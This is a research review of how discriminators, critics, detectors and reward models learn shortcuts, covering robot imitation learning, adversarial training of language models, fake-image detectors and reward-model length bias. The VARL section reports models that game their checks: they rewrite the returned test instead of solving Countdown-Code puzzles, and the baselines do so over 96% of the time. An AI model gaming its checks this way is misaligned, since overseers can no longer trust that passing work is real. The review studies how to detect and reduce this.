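An older approach does specify what the discriminator should ignore. In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) set out to train a simulated robot from demonstrations seen from another viewpoint. An ordinary discriminator would soon learn to recognise the viewpoint, so they divided theirs into three networks.

- A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers.
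- A behaviour classifier uses these numbers, from two images a few steps apart, to estimate whether the behaviour is expert. Its output becomes the reward.
- A domain classifier uses them to guess the setting, meaning the expert's version of the environment or the learner's.

Stadie and colleagues used gradient reversal, a technique they took from computer vision. The domain classifier trains normally, but the algorithm reverses the sign of its error signal when it reaches the feature extractor. The extractor is therefore adjusted to make the classifier less accurate, so it learns to discard information about the setting.

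Removing information about the setting works only if the two classifiers have different labels to learn. If the expert's setting contained only expert behaviour and the learner's setting only beginner behaviour, the two sets of labels would be identical, and removing information about the setting would also remove information about skill. Stadie and colleagues therefore also collected failed attempts in the expert's setting. TRAIL's random movements serve the same purpose, because they show the expert's setting without skilled behaviour.

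The method learned reasonable policies on three simple tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. In the first two, the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees, and some colours and the arm's length also differed. Policies trained without gradient reversal did much worse. If the reversal was too weak, the features still revealed the setting, and if it was too strong, it destroyed the information needed to recognise good behaviour. On the pendulum, changing the camera angle left too little information to learn from, so Stadie and colleagues changed only the pendulum's colour.

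Żołna and colleagues tried gradient reversal on their robot arms and found that it did not adequately prevent shortcuts, though they give no figures. They point out that it was designed for differences between settings, while their discriminators also learned shortcuts within a single setting. For example, the discriminators memorised block positions even though the demonstrations and the robot's episodes came from the same simulator, with the same kinds of block.

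*Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2017 method with a new one on simulated robots that learn from videos of robots with different bodies. In one task, a "cheetah" with one front leg and one back leg learns to run from videos of an upright two-legged walker. On six such transfers, the 2017 method's average return, which measures forward speed, was between 0.00 and 0.02 on five and 1.38 on the sixth. The new method averaged between 1.04 and 4.54. These results suggest that the 2017 method works poorly when the learner's body differs from the expert's. They do not overturn the 2017 results, because this test is much harder than a new camera angle.

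The new method keeps the central idea of training an encoder to hide the setting from a classifier. It does this for each frame separately before it processes sequences. It also adds a decoder that must rebuild the original image from the encoder's features, which makes it harder for the encoder to discard limb positions along with the scenery. When Kim and colleagues used only whole sequences, the method adapted poorly on the two transfers they examined.

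They also describe a different way a discriminator can go wrong. If expert behaviour looks very unlike random behaviour, a discriminator trained to separate the two may give a high score to anything slightly better than random, so the learner gains little reward by improving further. Their remedy is to train a second classifier on how far through a demonstration each frame comes. A frame halfway through is labelled 0.75 and the last frame 1, while frames from random behaviour are labelled 0. The learner gets more reward when its frames resemble the later part of a demonstration. This assumes that later is better, which suits a robot moving along a track but not a task that returns to its starting point.

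### Demanding the same rule in every setting

Ovinnikov and Buhmann look for features whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions change, instead of asking the designer for irrelevant frames. They add a penalty from invariant risk minimisation, a method for training ordinary classifiers.

The penalty works by checking whether the discriminator's confidence suits each setting. Imagine multiplying its raw output by a number w, which is normally 1. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in some setting, the discriminator is too hesitant or too confident there. A cue that is right 80% of the time in one setting and 90% in another will cause this, because no single level of confidence suits both. For each setting e, the discriminator therefore minimises

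$$L_e + \lambda \left(\frac{dL_e}{dw}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

where L_e is the usual loss in that setting and λ is the strength of the penalty. A shortcut that is equally reliable in every setting goes unpunished.

The data must therefore come from more than one setting. Demonstrations by different people can provide this variety, and Ovinnikov and Buhmann argue that stored episodes from earlier versions of the policy can too. They also suggest that the settings don't need explicit labels. This is harder to accept, because if all the data are in one pool, a discriminator that fits the pool well already has a suitable level of confidence and passes the check whether or not it uses shortcuts. Lin and colleagues' proof that a shortcut cannot be identified without extra information or assumptions supports this doubt.

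Their main results come from four simulated walking and running tasks, with ten expert trajectories. The table gives the true task reward for policies trained with GAIL. The learning algorithm SAC reuses stored episodes from earlier policies, while PPO learns only from recent episodes.

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SAC | 2,163 ± 1,835 | 3,292 ± 1,366 | 4,291 ± 1,243 |
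| HalfCheetah, SAC | 942 ± 383 | 1,983 ± 383 | 2,353 ± 733 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,080 ± 951 | 2,819 ± 984 | 3,316 ± 956 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 3,129 ± 1,453 | 3,076 ± 1,276 | 3,705 ± 1,069 |
| Ant, PPO | 18 ± 12 | −28 ± 101 | 26 ± 20 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 2,577 ± 1,324 | 4,118 ± 1,215 | 2,788 ± 1,015 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,860 ± 1,115 | 2,709 ± 977 | 3,174 ± 924 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 2,649 ± 1,129 | 1,946 ± 782 | 3,444 ± 1,033 |

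The invariance penalty has a higher average score than no penalty in all eight rows of the table. The same holds in eight further comparisons using AIRL, a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains a reward function that can be extracted and reused. Gains in all sixteen comparisons are unlikely to be due to luck. The size of the gains is much less certain, since only HalfCheetah with SAC has ranges that do not overlap in the table. On HalfCheetah with PPO, the gradient penalty did far better than the invariance penalty. On Ant with PPO, every method failed to come close to the expert's score of about 4,300.

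These tasks also contain no known shortcut. The robots learned from measurements of their own bodies instead of images, and nobody added an irrelevant feature on purpose. The penalty could have helped by making the discriminator less confident in general, as a gradient penalty does. Ovinnikov and Buhmann leave experiments with images to future work.

Their navigation task is a better test because it deliberately adds irrelevant variation by giving the experts different intermediate goals. Ovinnikov and Buhmann varied the strength of the penalty and the number of discriminator updates per training round. They describe the penalty's effect as consistently positive, but their numbers do not support this. With GAIL and two updates per round, the discriminator without a penalty scored −22,320 ± 2,182 (closer to zero is better), while the four penalised versions scored between −27,169 and −32,414.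 The unpenalised score was the best in the whole table and slightly better than the expert's −23,665.

Across GAIL and AIRL, the table allows 32 comparisons between a penalised discriminator and the unpenalised one with the same number of updates. The penalised one did better in exactly 16. The best of the four penalty strengths beat the unpenalised version in seven cases out of eight, but the best of four tries will often beat a single try by chance. If the penalty made no difference, this would happen in about 6.4 cases out of eight. So the experiment that came closest to testing the removal of a shortcut gives little evidence that the penalty removed one.

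### Removing appearance from the input

More recent work on imitation from video has tried to remove the difference before the video reaches the discriminator. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) converts ordinary video into a record of changes in brightness, similar to the output of an event camera. For each pixel, the method subtracts the logarithm of the brightness in one frame from the logarithm in the next. It records +1 if the pixel brightened by more than a threshold, −1 if it darkened by more than the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Lighting that makes the whole video twice as bright adds log 2 to both logarithms, and the subtraction cancels it. The conversion is a feature map, a function that reduces an input to chosen properties, and it needs no training.

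One experiment compared the brightness method with the contrastive method from *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, which trains a network to produce similar features for differently altered versions of an image. The tasks were simulated movement tasks in which the expert's video and the learner's differed in lighting or colour. When the background differed, the brightness method scored 858 ± 108 and the contrastive method 441 ± 328. When the floor differed, the scores were 603 ± 271 and 123 ± 55. In a setting called Full, the brightness method scored 898 ± 48, close to the expert's level, and the contrastive method scored 203 ± 78.

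The advantage was less clear when a simulated hand had to open a door or use a hammer. These policies also received the true task reward, which makes the discriminator's contribution harder to judge. With changed lighting, the contrastive method did better on the door, scoring 150 ± 5 against 111 ± 59. With changed colours, the brightness method scored 106 ± 48 on the door and the contrastive method 79 ± 81. Ramazzina and colleagues call this significantly better, but with only four runs each and such wide spreads, the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider on the hammer task with changed colours, at 177 ± 9 against 118 ± 74.

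Such a conversion can also remove information that a task needs. Ramazzina and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsuitable for tasks that depend on appearance, as sorting blocks by colour would. It may also leave shortcuts in place. With a still camera, motionless objects would vanish completely, so the researchers shift one of the two frames by a pixel to keep some of the static content visible. The edges of motionless blocks would then remain, and a discriminator could presumably still memorise where the blue and green blocks were, even though the conversion removes the gripper's colour.

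Neither Ramazzina and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared their methods with TRAIL, so their results do not show whether the newer methods would do better on TRAIL's tasks. The results do add support for the diagnosis behind TRAIL, because methods that did too little about irrelevant visual differences often failed in both groups' tests.

Similar shortcuts appear in robots trained without a discriminator. In vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, the policy may learn to guess the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies gradient reversal to this problem. It reports that continually changing the visual features during training can be enough to make the instruction more reliable than they are, even if they remain partly informative. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in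 Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) instead trains the policy to predict features of future images with the irrelevant appearance removed, and includes a test on a physical robot.

A policy can be poor even if the discriminator did not learn a shortcut. In the Klask experiments by Sohm and colleagues, the discriminator's score fell slightly but steadily as the peg got farther from the ball. Staying near the ball is a real part of good play, and the reward used to train the expert included a term for it. But the discriminator's input covered only one moment at a time, so it could score the peg's position but not how play was developing. Sohm and colleagues suggest adding a history of recent moments to the input. They also propose using such discriminators to find useful terms for a hand-written reward, even when the discriminator itself works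 poorly as one.

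## Do language-model discriminators take shortcuts too?

At least one language-model discriminator did take a shortcut. Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator on complete short stories, some written by people and some by the model in training, and the discriminator came to rely heavily on length. Length is a shortcut, like the colour of a robot's gripper, because a long story is not necessarily a good one.

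In the robot experiments, discriminators relied more on shortcuts as the policy improved. Some researchers who train language models expect the opposite. They argue that the generator copies superficial features until these no longer help the discriminator, which then has to judge the substance. The experiments support this for some features and contradict it for others.

### Story length and feature maps

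Damani and colleagues' method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies the correctness check by the discriminator's score. Each output passes through a feature map before it reaches the discriminator.

An output that fails the check gets no reward, whatever score the discriminator gives it, so the discriminator needs training only on outputs that pass. Correctness can't separate those outputs from correct demonstrations, so the discriminator has to learn other differences, such as style. VARL is designed so that the checker enforces correctness and the demonstrations supply everything the checker misses.

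The feature map controls which other differences the discriminator can use. For bug fixes, it deletes the model's reasoning and keeps the code. For stories, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, writes a compressed description of each story's plot, style, tone and similar attributes, and the discriminator reads only that description.

Damani and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical version whose discriminator read the full stories. That version earned less reward from the model that judged story quality, and its training was less stable. Because the discriminator relied on length, the length of the generated stories swung widely.

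A plausible cause is that the discriminator lags behind the generator. If the human stories are longer than the generated ones, the discriminator rewards length, and the generator writes longer stories until they exceed the human ones. The discriminator then learns that very long stories come from the generator and starts to reward shorter ones. A perfect discriminator that updated instantly would avoid this, because its score would favour only lengths that are more common among the human stories than among the generated ones.

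The descriptions remove most of the information about length, but they also remove other information. A summary of plot and tone may not mention clumsy sentences, and the discriminator then cannot penalise them. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of feature map strongly influences what the generator learns to imitate. A feature map, like the constraining sets used in robotics, is only as good as the designer's judgement of what is relevant.

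In their bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator also evidently learned an easily visible feature, the size of an edit, without learning whether the code worked. Human programmers usually change only a few tokens of a buggy program. A generator trained on the discriminator's score alone learned to make similarly small edits, but it didn't fix more bugs. With the correctness check included, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Damani and colleagues explain that the size of an edit is directly visible in the demonstrations, while its correctness is only implicit. They wanted small edits, so edit size was not a shortcut in the usual sense.

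### When rare behaviour is a fault

A discriminator gives low scores to anything the generator does much more often than the experts do. This is harmful when the behaviour is irrelevant, but it can be useful when the behaviour is cheating.

Damani and colleagues tested this with Countdown-Code, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four integers using arithmetic to reach a target. The model returns two files, one containing its answer and the other containing the test. During training, the checker runs the returned answer against the returned test, so the model can pass by rewriting the test instead of solving the puzzle. Damani and colleagues measured this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, as the gap between the scores on the returned test and the original test.

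Another AI model, o4-mini, supplied the demonstrations, 10% of which contained the hack. The baselines learned to copy these demonstrations and then trained on the checker's reward, in some versions with a penalty for drifting from the copying model's word-by-word probabilities. All of them hacked more than 96% of the time. With VARL, hacking fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with an honest checker.

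The density ratio explains how the discriminator could help even though some demonstrations were bad. Suppose hacks make up 10% of the demonstrations and 90% of the generator's passing outputs. An ideal discriminator then gives a hack a score of 0.1 and an honest solution 0.9. Since both pass the flawed check, the honest solution gets nine times the reward. This fits the training record, in which hacking rose at around step 30 and then quickly fell to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator classified them as generator outputs.

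This calculation does not explain why hacking fell as low as 1%. When hacks make up 10% of the passing outputs, an ideal discriminator scores hacks and honest solutions equally, and below 10% it would favour hacks. Real discriminators can depart from the ideal, and this one did so in a way that helped reduce hacking. But the same reasoning suggests that if half the demonstrations had contained hacks, the discriminator might have encouraged them.

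Multiplying the two scores also mattered. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, a hack that the discriminator detected could still get about 1 point from the checker, whereas with multiplication it gets about 0. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, probably because there was no easy hack to discourage.

The discriminator's sensitivity to unusual frequencies also helped with the stories. An ominous tone is not a fault in any single story, but a discriminator can learn that it is more common in generated stories than in human ones. When the generator was trained only to get good ratings from a language model, more than half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. VARL kept the range of tones and styles closer to that of the human stories.

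### Can the generator use up the shortcuts?

In VARL, a separate check protects the main goal. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) removed that check in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their method, RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning), uses the discriminator's score as the only reward for answers in a valid format.

They acknowledge the worry that the discriminator will learn length, formatting or word choice, and that the generator will learn only to imitate these. They answer that co-training can act as a curriculum. As the generator matches the superficial features, those features become less informative, so the discriminator must find deeper ones. They say that how far this goes depends on the discriminator's capability and on how hard the deeper features are to infer from examples.

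The first part of this argument holds for any feature that the generator copies perfectly, as in the earlier example of one-line summaries. But the generator may not copy all the superficial features, and even if it does, the discriminator may not find the deeper ones.

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with known correct answers, which they used for evaluation but not for training. The generator had to multiply two four-digit numbers, solve Countdown-Code puzzles, or convert a text description of a molecule's structure into its chemical formula. It wrote out its reasoning, but the discriminator received only the answer.

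The table compares RAL with training on an exact checker and with direct copying of the reference answers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters. The smaller discriminator in each row is the same size as the generator. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards instead of accuracies.

| Task | Smaller discriminator | Larger discriminator | Exact checker | Copying references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
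| Multiplication | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.949 (4B) | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Chemical formula | 0.773 (8B) | 0.816 (32B) | 0.679 | 0.945 |

The larger discriminators did better every time. In the first two tasks they roughly matched the exact checker, with overlapping margins of error. On chemical formulas both discriminators beat the checker, though plain copying did best of all. The discriminators may have beaten the checker because it gives every wrong answer the same reward, so a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong, whereas a discriminator can still score the least wrong one higher. RAL also trained for longer than the checker baselines, and Bou and colleagues report the best result that each run reached on the evaluation set, which would tend to favor a method whose results fluctuate.

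These results show that a generator can learn to give correct answers from a discriminator's score. They are weaker evidence that co-training removes shortcuts, because the tasks offered few to remove. Bou and colleagues point out that a number or a chemical formula has almost no style.

The discriminators also had help from their instructions. For multiplication, the instructions described the reference class as exact products. For Countdown-Code, they listed the rules that a valid solution follows. The Countdown-Code discriminator also received only the arithmetic expression and a note of whether the test file had changed, which is a strict feature map. The chemistry instructions asked only whether an answer was a reference or model-generated, so that task better tests whether a discriminator can learn a standard from examples.

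This help may explain why Damani and colleagues got a conflicting result. When they trained on the discriminator's score alone in their own version of Countdown-Code, the generator hacked little but barely improved at the puzzles. Their discriminator read both files in full and was about the same size as the generator. The two groups also used different models and demonstrations, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

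The RAL runs provide more direct evidence on the claim. In multiplication, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% as the generator improved, but its scores still tended to be higher for answers with smaller errors, as the curriculum argument predicts. In Countdown-Code, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above chance throughout. Bou and colleagues suggest that this may partly be because each puzzle has many correct solutions. GPT-5.5 wrote the reference solutions, and the discriminator may have recognised the kinds of correct expressions GPT-5.5 tended to write. If so, a difference irrelevant to correctness persisted through thousands of training steps, though it didn't stop the generator from improving.

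### Fixed and co-trained discriminators

If co-training works by making old cues useless, a discriminator that never updates should fail because the generator finds a cue it rewards and exaggerates it.

Bou and colleagues found an example when they trained a model to write research abstracts. The real abstracts used as references were all medical or biomedical, but the generator's instructions asked only for a plausible abstract. In one run, the reward came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a prompted judge with fixed weights. It compared each generated abstract with a real one and labeled one of them as real. The judge's instructions, unlike the generator's, named the subject area of the real abstracts.

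The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Their wording differed, so a simple check for repeated text could have missed the problem. A separate prompt, which asked the same Haiku model whether an abstract was clearly biomedical, excluded this kind of environmental toxicology. With a co-trained discriminator instead, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity fell at first, then returned to about its starting level.

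The two discriminators differed in more than co-training. The co-trained one, Qwen3-14B, scored abstracts one at a time and gave graded probabilities, whereas Haiku compared them in pairs and gave a reward of 0 or 1. Any of these differences, including the change of model, could have contributed to the collapse.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", offers a cleaner comparison. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to distinguish GPT-5-Chat's answers from a student's, and used the discriminator's score as the student's reward. They call this Generative Adversarial Distillation.

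For the fixed version, they first trained the student to copy the teacher's answers and then froze it. They trained the discriminator on the frozen student's outputs, froze the discriminator, and resumed training the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words). When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

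The only student answers in the fixed discriminator's training data were early ones. If the teacher's answers were usually longer than those, the discriminator could have learned to score longer answers higher without learning when an answer is too long. A co-trained discriminator would soon train on the 1,300-token answers, labelled as the student's, and learn to give them lower scores.

The main results on length warrant some caution because Chi and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report partly for acceptable response length. Baseten, which sells model-training services, later repeated the co-trained method with a different teacher and student and also reported no runaway length.

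Chi and colleagues also found that a student trained by direct copying shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the adversarially trained student did, but GPT-4o rated the adversarially trained student higher. The discriminator therefore seems to have rewarded more than the teacher's local phrasing, although the evidence for better quality comes from another language model.

Co-training can thus stop a generator from pushing one feature to an extreme, but it does not guarantee a steady result. The discriminator that read full stories was also co-trained, and story length still swung back and forth.

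### A constant feature that counted as success

In the abstract-writing experiment, biomedical subject matter was a constant feature of the references, and many of the generator's early outputs lacked it. The loss function does not distinguish this feature from the gripper's colour in the robot experiments. Bou and colleagues counted learning it as a success because they wanted to know whether the generator could discover the subject without being told.

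If a designer wanted a model for every science and used medical papers only because they were easy to collect, they would call the same result a shortcut.

The 5,000 references were also all between 200 and 350 words long, and nearly all came from papers published between 2024 and 2026. The discriminator could reward an abstract for having a similar length or mentioning recent topics, whether or not anyone wanted this. Bou and colleagues removed one possible cue by replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces in both sets. In effect, the researchers themselves chose to treat layout as irrelevant and subject matter as relevant.

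### What remained in the grant abstracts

The most demanding test of RAL used abstracts from grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Bou and colleagues gave the generator only a proposal's title and trained it against a discriminator with 235 billion parameters, about seven times the generator's size. They showed evaluators the title with one real and one generated abstract, and asked which was generated. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator chose wrongly, so 50% means the evaluator did no better than guessing.

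People with a biomedical PhD, or studying for one, couldn't reliably tell the abstracts apart. After RAL training, the generator fooled them 55% of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points, compared with human fooling rates of 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. The generator's rate was already 44% before RAL training, so training added only about 11 points, and some of that gain may be chance.

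Five language models were harder to fool. Generated abstracts fooled them about 35% of the time on average, up from at most 4% before training. The models still identified the generated abstract about 65% of the time, so some detectable difference remained after co-training.

Bou and colleagues suggest that language models may notice subtle differences that people miss, but they did not test this. The differences could be in style, such as slightly unusual word frequencies, or in content. For one title about kidney injury, the real proposal was for an early-career award and described the applicant's training and mentors, which the generated abstract did not mention. One example does not establish a pattern, but a title alone does not supply that kind of detail.

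The generator may be unable to remove some differences between its abstracts and real ones. A real abstract can report preliminary results from a laboratory, while a generator given only a title has to invent any results it includes. An evaluator with access to the laboratory's records could tell the two apart every time, however well the generator wrote.

This also complicates the idea that the discriminator moved from superficial features to deeper ones. Bou and colleagues found that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, which stated hypotheses, based them on supposed preliminary findings, and proposed experiments to test them. These properties are deeper than length or punctuation, but the findings were fictional and nobody assessed whether the proposed research was worth funding. The generator had learned what a good proposal looks like, but it is unclear whether it had also learned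 to propose good science.

### Tricks that come back

The curriculum argument depends on a cue becoming permanently useless to the discriminator once the generator has matched it. Training records from several groups suggest that cues often become useful again, because a discriminator trained only on current outputs can forget what it learned earlier.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports this in a method called RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). The discriminator, called a critic, compares an expert answer with a generated answer to the same question. It reasons in writing, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both the generator and the critic.

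The tie option is meant to help when the two answers are equally good, because a critic forced to choose would be guessing and the generator would receive random rewards. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. The generator received 1 if the critic mistook its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

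With these rewards, the critic gains from choosing an answer over calling a tie only if it expects to be right more than 55% of the time. It has no reason to use a weak cue that would make it right 54% of the time. But the tie option doesn't protect against the strongest shortcuts, because a perfect shortcut would earn the critic 1 every time and the generator 0, whether its answers were good or bad.

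On a set of mathematics problems, RARO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for training with an exact checker. Cai and colleagues also tested a smaller model, which scored 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without ties, and 36.9% without the pairwise comparison. Its score fell most, to 35.4%, when they removed the replay buffer, a store of past answers that supplies half of the critic's training examples.

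Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues concluded that the generator was cycling through a fixed set of tricks, reusing each one once the critic could no longer detect it. Eventually the critic output a tie every time, and learning stopped. In poetry writing, the rewards sometimes oscillated even with the buffer, although quality improved overall.

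Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied the same problem in the method that Chi and colleagues had introduced. Its discriminator learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and its ideal score for an answer y is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{q(y)} + c$$

where q is the distribution of student answers that the discriminator trains on, and c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Normally q covers only the student's latest answers. Ma and colleagues drew half of it from earlier stages of training, while the student itself continued to learn only from new answers.

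The one-line summary shows how this could help. Suppose every teacher answer ends with a summary, and the student has learned to add one every time. If the discriminator trains only on the latest answers, it sees no student answers without a summary, so it could forget to penalise a missing one, and the student could stop adding them. If half the student answers in training instead come from a time when only 1% had summaries, nearly half of all the student answers lack one, and the discriminator keeps learning that a missing summary means "student".

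The mixture improved results by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on the latest answers alone, across two student models and three language-model judges. The discriminator's accuracy on new answers also fell below 50% only once, compared with six times without the mixture. When accuracy is below 50%, the student has found something that makes its answers look more like the teacher's to the discriminator than the teacher's own answers do.

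Bou and colleagues also trained the discriminator on past outputs in their grant experiment, though not in their basic method. The discriminator's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on older ones stayed high. This fits a version of the curriculum claim in which the generator keeps matching old cues only as long as the discriminator can still detect them. If so, removing past outputs from the training could make those cues useful again.

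### Why text and robots may differ

The robot researchers predicted that discriminators would rely more on shortcuts as the policy improved, while Bou and colleagues predict that discriminators will rely on them less. Both groups reason from the fact that a discriminator uses whatever features still separate the two sets, but they disagree about which features those will be late in training.

One likely reason is that a language model can change the subject, length or format of its output to match the references, while a robot cannot change the colour of its gripper, however good it becomes at the task.

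This explanation is an inference, and not all the experiments fit it well. A language model fully controls the length of its text, yet the stories kept overshooting the right length instead of settling there. A generator may also be able to produce a feature but almost never do so, which leaves training nothing to reward. And text can contain features that the generator does not control, such as true laboratory results or traces of how someone processed the reference files.

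The two groups of experiments also differ in other ways. Żołna and colleagues had 100 demonstrations per task, which their discriminators could memorise. Bou and colleagues had between 5,000 and 20,000 references, and their discriminators were language models that had already learned a good deal about arithmetic and medicine. Bou and colleagues also trained the generator with GRPO, whose rescaling within groups can largely cancel the effect of a shortcut that affects every answer equally. A text generator could therefore do well even while its discriminator still uses a shortcut.

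A direct test would plant a shortcut in a text task and vary only whether the generator can copy it. Researchers could take the chemistry task, where they can measure true accuracy, and add a short marker to every reference answer. In one condition, the generator could write the marker too, and a few of its starting examples would include the marker so that the generator could learn to use it. In the other condition, software would delete the marker from the generator's answers before the discriminator received them. The discriminator, the references and the training algorithm would be the same in both.

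At regular intervals, the researchers would give the discriminator two copies of an answer that differ only in the marker, record how much the score changes, and measure the accuracy of the generator's answers. If control is the explanation, accuracy should recover in the first condition once the generator has copied the marker, and the discriminator should again score correct answers higher than wrong ones with the same marker. In the second condition, the marker should continue to dominate the scores, and accuracy should stall.

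The test would need to run both with and without rescaling within groups, because rescaling might prevent the second condition from failing. It would also need to vary a safeguard in RAL that skips most of the discriminator's updates when its accuracy is too high. A marker that the generator can never copy would trigger this safeguard almost constantly, which could keep the discriminator from fully learning the shortcut but also from learning any chemistry. If the generator did equally well in both conditions without either safeguard, control would not explain the result, and the discriminator's capability would become the more likely explanation.

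## Do graders trained on labelled examples learn how the examples were made?

Some graders do learn how their examples were made. Detectors of AI-generated images have learned to recognise a file format, and probes for test awareness the layout of benchmark questions. Probes for harmful requests also rely on shortcuts when their training data come from only two datasets. Probes trained on many datasets still do worse on new datasets, but the reason is less clear.

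The problem starts when developers collect harmful and harmless examples from different sources, for example harmful prompts from a published benchmark and harmless ones from chat logs. The best possible classifier for separating the two collections gives a prompt the score r/(1 + r), the same formula as the best discriminator, but r is now how common the prompt is in the harmful collection divided by how common it is in the harmless one. If content and layout are independent within each collection, r is again the product of a content ratio and a layout ratio. A harmless prompt whose content alone would give it a score of 0.1 has a content ratio of 1/9. If its layout is 99 times as common in the harmful collection as in the harmless one, r is 11 and the prompt scores 0.92.

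A shortcut has different consequences here than in adversarial training. Developers usually finish training a classifier before they use it, and there may be no generator learning from its scores. In that case, the shortcut neither becomes more important as a generator improves nor stops working because a generator has learned to copy it, but it still biases the classifier's measurements. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of answers with bullet points and 5% of all others, whether or not they are harmful. If a chatbot goes from using bullet points in 10% of its answers to 50%, its measured rate of harmful answers rises from 14% to 50%, although the answers are no more harmful than before.

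A grader that does well on its own test set and badly on another may have learned a shortcut, but there are other explanations. The second test set may contain kinds of harm that the training data lacked (an ordinary distribution shift). The people who labelled the two datasets may have meant different things by "harmful". The best evidence for a shortcut comes from experiments that change an example's format or wording separately from its content.

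### Image detectors and file formats

A detector of generated images is meant to identify an image's origin, but it can still take a shortcut by relying on how the files were stored instead of on traces left by the image generator.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined this question in GenImage, a large benchmark that combines photographs with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding detail and leaves faint marks in the picture. The generated images are in PNG format, which discards nothing. The photographs also vary in size, while each generator produces a single size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels square. Grommelt and colleagues found the same mismatch in compression in five other datasets they checked, at least for most of the photographs.

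They first compressed the generated test images. Even at a JPEG quality of 95, which discards little, the detectors averaged only 54% accuracy because they now labelled many generated images as photographs. But compression could have destroyed the generators' traces, so this result alone doesn't show that the detectors relied on the file format.

The second test avoids the problem by using real photographs that had never been compressed. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of these photographs as natural. After compression at quality 95 it classified 94.8% as natural, and at quality 60 it classified all of them as natural. Compression changed the detector's answers even though every photograph was real, which clearly shows that the detector had learned a shortcut from how its training data was constructed.

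The evidence on size is less direct. A detector trained on the generator with 128-pixel images correctly classified most photographs, except those with a side of roughly 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector, trained on 1,024-pixel images, did worse on large photographs. Large and small photographs may differ in other ways, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that each detector had trouble near the size of its training images.

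Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on generated images and photographs with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across the benchmark's generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% with one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% with another, even though the new training sets had less than a quarter as many images. Accuracy fell in one case, by about 7 points, when detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion were tested on images from Wukong, another generator. Both generators produce 512-pixel images, so the old detectors had probably relied partly on size to recognise Wukong's images. Testing on a new source can therefore miss a shortcut that also works on the training source.

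Matching compression and size may leave other differences. Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs than the one in GenImage, so a detector could learn the style of each collection. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) therefore controls format and content separately. Some of its tests use raw format for both real and generated images, and others use generated images based on automatic descriptions of real ones. The detector in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) relies on a model of real images, so it has no contrast between file formats to learn from. The paper still checks the results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, because a mismatch in format could distort the test as well as the training.

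### Reward models and long answers

The training data for a reward model need not contain provenance leakage, since both answers in a pair can come from the same chatbot. But if people usually choose the longer answer, the reward model can learn to favour length. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on why they chose it, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more of the question, or it may just be padded.

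*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 onwards in which reward rises with length independently of content quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites Singhal and colleagues (2024) for the finding that reward models often score long answers highly regardless of how helpful they are. It also measures possible biases towards paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks by counting them in the answers.

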